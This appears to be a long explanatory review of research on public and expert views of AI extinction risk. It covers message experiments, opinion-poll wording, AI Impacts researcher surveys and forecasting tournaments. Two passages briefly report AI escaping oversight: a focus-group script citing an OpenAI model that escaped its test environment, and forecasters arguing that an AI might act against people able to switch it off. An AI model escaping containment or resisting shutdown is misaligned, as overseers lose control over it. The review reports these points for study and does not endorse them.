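Even so, a short text in a survey can reduce people's support for dealing with a problem. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. If reading about extinction reduced concern about present harms in a similar way, an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's had a reasonable chance of detecting it. This is only a rough inference, because Brodeur and colleagues' messages were about the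 same topic they asked people to judge.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

A talk might change people's views more than five headlines do. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

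Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose one of seven bands, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

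The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, using the middle of each band, but that makes the change sound larger than it was. The median jumps a whole band as soon as enough people near the middle cross into the next one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it.

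Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

The audience was unusually worried even before the talk. Its initial median estimate was about ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted the question, though that survey had not told researchers to assume unimpeded development. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction was already 93 percent before Soares spoke, and was 96 percent afterwards. The study had no control group, Soares was both speaker and co-author, and people may feel some pressure to agree with someone they have just listened to for an hour. The survey also didn't ask about present harms, so it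 can't show whether the extra concern about extinction replaced concern about those harms.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds can produce higher figures than comparing their answers before and after. In a small pilot by Wilson, 79 percent of participants reported being more concerned after reading about catastrophic risks from AI for an average of three minutes. At Harvard, people gave their estimates twice, and a third raised them after an hour.

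### Whether extinction messages get people to act

Some people who take extinction seriously think talking about it is bad campaigning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce a public movement and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety.

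A test in October 2025 compared 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

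In the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper nevertheless summarises this as the worst result "across all demographics".

This kind of test only compares messages with one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still make people more likely to act than no message at all. Nobody measured whether participants did anything afterwards. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and in the mental health theme, one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the result for the whole theme.

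Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that they affect how people respond to AI messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to build support around present harms and then direct it towards safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which might also help prevent a catastrophe. The message test doesn't show whether support can be redirected in this way. They concede that public pressure could stall at measures such as age restrictions on chatbots, which would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

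A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that figure combines all the groups, so it does not show which text persuaded them.

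The post is a second-hand account by someone arguing for a change of strategy, so its numbers call for some caution. Still, the same message came last in both the British and American tests, although the results for jobs differed and the American test did not include environmental harms. The post also contrasts about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because attending a protest takes far more time than signing a petition.

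Campaigners may be able to talk about both current problems and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026, recommended starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and only then raising catastrophe. Focus groups can suggest an order worth trying, but comparing it with others would require a randomised experiment.

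People can care about extinction even when messages about it score low. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people considered preventing human extinction, from any cause, a priority that deserved far more resources. They may still see nothing they can do about it.

These results count against the claim that extinction talk captures the public's attention. If people find it the least compelling message about AI, it is unlikely to displace many of their other concerns. Legislators and funders may respond differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this helped people find work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Extinction warnings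 could therefore have changed what institutions do with little effect on most of the public.

### From readers to institutions

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assessed the institutional version of the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms. As they set out the argument, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. These effects then distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would cause distraction.

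They found the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI soared, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. Technology executives had political influence long before they were asked about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. AI ethics organisations also continued to receive funding.

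Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The larger problem is that this evidence shows present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have got without the warnings. Without them, Newsom might have signed more bills on deepfakes, or fewer. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator might have to choose between the two goals.

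Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether extinction messages draw institutions' attention away from other concerns. A person can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

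These experiments may not settle the question for individuals either. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, while the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The effect of one reading might fade within a day, or repeated reading might have a larger effect. Paid participants also read what researchers gave them, whereas someone at home who is absorbed by an article about extinction can skip the one about biased hiring.

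The questionnaire could also fail to detect distraction. Distracted people would often stop thinking of present harms, but asking them to rate bias and job losses reminds them of both. A reader who had forgotten about biased software could still call it a serious problem when asked.

### What would settle it

A better experiment would follow readers for months. Researchers could give volunteers a news app and randomly vary the stories it shows them. One group would get extinction stories in addition to the usual AI news, a second would get them in place of stories about present harms, and a third would get no extinction stories. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of missing other news. Every few weeks, researchers would ask volunteers an open question about what worries them most, before naming any harms, and have them divide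 a real donation among charities working on different problems.

Institutions are harder to study because extinction warnings tend to arrive alongside other AI news. The pause letter came so soon after GPT-4 that either could have caused a change in legislation that spring. To separate the effects, a group of newspapers could agree to run prominent extinction stories in randomly chosen weeks. Researchers would then count articles, parliamentary questions and hearings about bias, fraud and jobs in the weeks that followed. If the critics are right, those counts should be lower than in other weeks. Swoboda and colleagues' reply is consistent with no change, or with a rise if interest in one danger from AI spreads to the rest.

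Foundations could run a cheaper test on their own grant reviewers. A randomly chosen half would read a briefing on extinction before dividing a fixed budget among proposals on all kinds of AI harm. Any extra money they gave to preventing extinction would have to come from other proposals, and comparing the two halves' choices would show whether it came from work on present harms.

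## What polls show about public fear of AI, and how wording changes it

Experiments can show how a text changes its readers' answers, but not how worried the public was beforehand. Pollsters try to measure that by questioning a sample chosen or weighted to resemble the whole population. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans in one such sample thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026, newspapers reported that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of this, and in a third poll by the end of that month, 73 percent were concerned about human survival. The figures come from three pollsters who asked three different questions, so the ten-point increases may not mean that fear rose.

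### Why 53, 63 and 73 percent are not a trend

The lowest figure comes from a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when YouGov asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53 percent said "somewhat" or "very" likely.

Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent.

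The highest figure comes from a question about feelings. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent of respondents said they were "very concerned" that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 35 percent said they were "somewhat concerned."

One person could give different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could tell YouGov that it is unlikely, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, because 5 percent is a high chance of everyone dying. The three pollsters could therefore have reported rising figures even if nobody had changed their mind all year. SmarterArticles nevertheless compares the YouGov and Public First results and concludes that belief in the danger "rose on cue" after the warnings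 by AI company staff that September.

Ipsos ran a fourth poll, of 2,545 adults, for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The four polls make little sense as a series, because fear would have had to more than halve in about two weeks.

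| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |
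| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | Risk of extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |

The last three polls look much more alike without the middle answers. Public First's two strongest answers add up to 37 percent, Quinnipiac's strongest is 38 percent, and Ipsos's figure is 33 percent. Grouping the answers this way is also a choice, since "significant" and "high" are different words, but it suggests that about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously. A further 26 to 35 percent chose a milder description, and whether they count as afraid depends on how the results are reported. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, reported Politico's 63 percent. The poll question was about risk rather than terror, and two in five of that majority had called the risk moderate.

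### How a question can produce its answer

People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A poll that offers only alarming statements can therefore make the public seem more alarmed than it is. Researchers can check for acquiescence by offering opposite statements and seeing whether people agree with both.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked Americans about several pairs of contrasting statements. In one pair, 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 percent must have agreed with both. Some of that overlap may be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, but the two statements are compatible because a technology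 can have both outcomes. In a pair that is harder to reconcile, 45.4 percent agreed that AI would make life better for the average person, and 34.9 percent agreed that it would make life worse. These add up to only 80 percent, so it is possible that nobody agreed with both. Acquiescence probably inflates agreement in some AI polls, but these figures do not suggest that people will agree with any statement.

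A question's wording can also give people reasons to say yes. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a September survey of 2,000 adults published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The same sentence gave examples, from developing biological and nuclear weapons to blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no, and 20 percent were unsure. Almost anything "could" be used dangerously, and someone worried only about blackmail would be counted with those who fear nuclear weapons.

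Some pollsters explain the issue before they ask about it. In a June 2026 questionnaire (AIPI, 2026), the AI Policy Institute told people that government experts had been working with companies to test advanced models before release, and that the tests concerned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. It then began to set out the views of people who supported the testing. This is a reasonable way to find out what people might think after hearing about a policy, but a poor way to find out what they thought beforehand, because most of the public has not just been given this information.

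Poll results on AI depend heavily on whether people can avoid taking sides. Ipsos asked nearly the same question in two polls a few weeks apart. In the first, finished on 20 September 2026 for Reuters with 1,277 adults, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 percent a positive one. The other half were unsure or gave no answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the second, an October poll for ABC and the Post, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Support for AI is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in three weeks. Nearly everyone picked a side in October, and many of them may have had no firm opinion.

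Polls about data centres provide a similar example. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people in February and March whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area, and 49 percent were opposed, while 30 percent chose "neither". Quinnipiac asked in mid-March about an AI data centre in people's community, and 65 percent were opposed. The words "AI" and "community" may explain some of the difference, but the "neither" option probably also drew some people who would otherwise have chosen a side.

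On 3–6 November 2026, the Russian pollster Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. The question was balanced, since it named both sides and let people decline to choose. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18 percent called the fears definitely justified and 41 percent rather justified, while 31 percent thought them exaggerated and 10 percent found it hard to answer. The newspaper's text rounds the combined 59 percent up to "more than 60". The result is not comparable with Politico's or Quinnipiac's because the question was about loss of control, which need not end in extinction.

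In Russia, 68 percent of people over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. The age pattern was reversed in an Ipsos poll in the United States, where 65 percent of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Perhaps the two countries differ, or perhaps young people everywhere dislike what AI is doing to society but find the idea of machines escaping human control somewhat far-fetched. It is unclear which explanation is right, because nobody asked both groups both questions.

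### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Pollsters can measure change only by asking the same question again in the same way. Quinnipiac has done this by asking whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 44 percent expected more harm in 2025 and 55 percent did in March 2026. By the end of September 2026 the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University describes as little changed. The share expecting more harm had therefore risen well before the autumn's warnings, and it did not rise further after them. This is weak evidence about fear of extinction, though, because someone newly afraid of extinction has no particular reason to change their answer about daily life.

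Concern about jobs shows the clearest upward trend. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs, even when Gallup asks workers about technology in general. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent worried about technology making their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

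The Pew Research Center has the longest of these series. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026, according to SmarterArticles. The Reuters/Ipsos question about society goes back only to March 2026. The September figure of 39 percent was the highest so far, up from 36 percent in August. The margin of error is three points, so the rise could easily be chance.

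Americans have become more negative about AI over several years, and more worried about jobs in particular. None of these repeated questions mentions extinction, so they don't measure whether Americans' fear of it rose in September 2026, or by how much.

Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents in March were very or somewhat concerned about AI. This does not show a rise from September's 73 percent, because the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival.

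In 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, with 51.9 percent of respondents afraid or very afraid, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, with 49.7 percent. This was the first year in which the researchers asked specifically about AI, as Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains, so these fears could hardly have made the top ten earlier, although Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presented AI as climbing the list. The order of places three to ten is also uncertain, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?*, because the survey had 1,221 respondents and a margin of error of 3.79 points.

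### What people name without prompting

Every poll described so far mentioned AI before asking people how they feel about it. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted, and measuring it requires an open question. Gallup asks a good one, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, and people can name more than one problem.

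In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults the question by telephone. The government and poor leadership came first with 28 percent, followed by immigration with 12 percent, and the economy in general and the cost of living with 11 percent each. In the first seven months of the year, the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1 percent only in April and otherwise stayed below half a percent. Some people who fear losing their work to AI may have answered "jobs", but the unemployment category never got more than 3 percent.

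Gallup's figures do not show whether the September warnings changed this. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the answers, the technology category never rises above 1 percent between March and September 2026, but the September interviews began on the first of the month, a week before the warnings started. After the warnings, 69 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Someone can follow such news and tell a pollster they are concerned without thinking AI is the country's most important problem.

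This test is hard to pass because a person whose third-greatest worry is AI may never mention it. Climate change did no better than AI in some months, and Gallup's whole category for the environment, pollution and climate change got 1 percent in July. The test also covers every kind of worry about AI, so it doesn't separate fear of extinction from concern about deepfakes. But it is close to what McCombs and Shaw asked voters in 1968, and by that standard, coverage of AI had not made AI one of the leading issues by early September 2026.

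Some of the evidence that seems to support this is weaker. SmarterArticles points out that AI was missing from the 16 domestic worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, and takes this to mean that people were not volunteering it. But the survey asked people how much they worried about each problem on a list, and Gallup had not put AI on it. Polling from the midterm elections of 3 November has a similar weakness. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The exit poll reported by CBS News (2026) had the same top two issues, but its voters were choosing from a list.

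From March to October 2025, Gallup also asked people in 107 countries to name the most important national problem, interviewing about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries, Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports. The interviews took place a year before the alarm of autumn 2026, so they show only that AI was not a leading national problem before then.

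### Which dangers people choose

When pollsters list several dangers, more people worry about the familiar ones. In the October Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that many jobs would disappear, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came last, at 33 percent. In April, Fox News asked voters whether AI helped or hurt various parts of life. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports that privacy got the worst ratings, with 63 percent saying AI hurt it, compared with 56 percent for job creation and 42 percent for the national economy.

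Extinction ranks last on the list, but it is still remarkable that a third of the country sees a high risk of it. The ranking counts against the claim that news coverage has made people think of AI mainly as a threat to survival. If it had, at least as many people should see a high risk of extinction as see a high risk of job losses. The ranking resembles the news itself, which covers economic and political harms far more often than extinction, although people also have their own experience of work and hacked accounts to draw on.

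When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity, 33 percent said autonomous AI agents doing so, and 12 percent had no opinion. YouGov found the same order when it interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others.

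The split between the 52 percent who chose human misuse and the 33 percent who chose autonomous AI doesn't show who cares about present harms and who fears extinction. Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and that would count as human misuse. A badly supervised agent that deleted a hospital's records would count as autonomous AI. Most people seem to doubt that the machine itself is the main danger.

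Democrats fear extinction from AI somewhat more than Republicans do, though the gap is smaller than on many other issues in American politics. Ipsos found that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, even though Trump had dismissed the warnings.

### Slowing AI down, or stopping it

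A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share who want to halt development depends on which other answers a poll offers.

Politico's pollster gave respondents two options. Forty-eight percent chose the view that AI was already "good enough" and development should be paused to reduce risks, while 31 percent chose carrying on because advanced AI could bring large benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 22 percent didn't know. The pollster offered no option for people who wanted companies to proceed more carefully.

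Slowing down was the most popular of Quinnipiac's four options, with 47 percent. Another 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," a fairly mild, conditional stop. CBS reports that YouGov's respondents mostly wanted AI to slow down and that very few wanted to stop it completely. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and only 13 percent a bad one. Campaigners for a pause can cite Politico's 48 percent and opponents can cite CBS, but a preference for slower development appears in every poll that allowed people to express it.

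Polls about international competition give mixed results. When Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But most of YouGov's respondents thought the United States had to develop AI to compete, and had to do so faster than China. Many people evidently want both safety and a lead. The polls don't show which they would give up if a slowdown let China move ahead, and politicians think they face that choice.

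More people support regulating AI than support any particular pace of development. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Because the question mentions a drawback, it is a better test of support for regulation than asking whether people want AI to be safe. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In October, two-thirds of respondents to an Ipsos poll, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

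Polls show little trust in AI companies or political parties to handle AI. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although about half of Politico's thought leaders who warned of extinction sincerely believed it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. About half of those in the October poll trusted neither party to handle AI. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and a third weren't sure.

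## What AI researchers and forecasters say, and how much they know

In autumn 2026, about a third of Americans told pollsters they took the danger of human extinction from AI very seriously. Whether that concern is excessive depends partly on what specialists think. Researchers have surveyed specialists about the risk since 2016, and their estimates range from zero to near certainty.

### The AI Impacts surveys

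AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known question, which sets no deadline, is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The survey team invited researchers who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part. This version of the question went to a random portion of them, and 1,321 answered. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

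The next survey went out in December 2024, but its results didn't appear until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site Smartmania, gives the same results, rounded.

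Researchers may have become somewhat more worried between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the figures don't show that their worry doubled. The median doubled, while the mean rose two points. When people answer in round numbers, or in bands as in the Harvard survey, the median can jump even if only a few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If two dozen of them had said 9 percent instead, the combined median would have been below 10. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent had answered 10 percent or more, depending on the wording.

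### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

If ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent, the median, or midpoint, is 5 percent. The mean is 15.8 percent, and the two highest answers contribute 11 of those points. The real answers are distributed similarly. Kauk (2026) found in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

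The median describes a typical respondent, and it would stay the same if everyone who said 70 percent had said 100. A headline that AI researchers see a 16 percent chance of catastrophe therefore gives a figure that most of them would consider too high. The mean can still be useful to someone who must decide how much to spend on prevention without knowing which of the ten researchers is right, because that person has good reason to give the 70 percent answer as much weight as the zero.

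The question's wording also affects the answers. In 2023, two of the three versions had a median of 5 percent. The third asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and chance may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that many respondents gave a rough impression rather than adding up the probabilities of particular events.

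### Who answers the surveys

Worried researchers may be more likely to answer these surveys. In 2023, 15 percent of the people contacted took part. In 2024 the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people responded, or about 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of those responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid participants, which should attract some people without strong feelings about the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

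Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They also gave a median of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm. Only 10.3 percent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample.

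Other biases point in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

These checks can't show what the 85 percent who didn't take part think, but they make it hard to believe that a small group of campaigners produced the 5 percent median. They are less reassuring about the mean, which depends heavily on a minority of high answers and would rise if very worried people were even slightly more likely to respond.

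The 2024 survey probably also included too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for names. It is unclear which way this biases the results, since these employees know more about the newest models but have also chosen to help build them. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

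### Which dangers researchers put first

A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about other risks. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came next, at 77 percent, and around 70 percent were similarly concerned about authoritarian control, inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. The figure was 46 percent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

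Extinction ranks even lower when the question is open-ended. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts points out that the survey had a response rate of 4 percent, so its large sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the result resembles Gallup's finding that Americans rarely mention AI unless a pollster brings it up.

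Many researchers see some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Most of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

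### A tournament between experts and forecasters

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusual accuracy, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a few years, but many know little about AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 participants estimated risks including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute could not check forecasts about extinction by 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so it rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

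The two groups still disagreed after the debate. Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute that the AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a world in which machines ruled billions of people would not count. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

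Some participants doubted that even a very capable system could kill everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would fight back. Others answered that such a system could try many methods, including engineered pathogens, and would need only one to work. They also thought it might have a motive, because people who could switch it off would be in its way.

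The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but that explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly as if it could. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

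By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

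Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and neither, taken individually, beat a simple formula that extended current trends. People's accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no relation to how likely they thought extinction was, so the results don't show that the specialists are right about extinction. The institute had hoped the early results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far they haven't.

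The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a smaller project in which sceptics and worried experts examined their disagreement together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. They were closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent. The two groups may therefore disagree partly about how soon things could go wrong, or how badly, and the sceptics may still expect a good deal of trouble eventually.

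### How the choice of experts changes the number

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the median expert's probability of this happening by 2100 as 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the disagreement between experts could therefore come from different expectations of what AI will be able to do in the next few years.

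People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. They have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else surveyed. But many of them probably entered the field because they already thought the danger was great, so the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from what they know and how much from who chooses to join the field.

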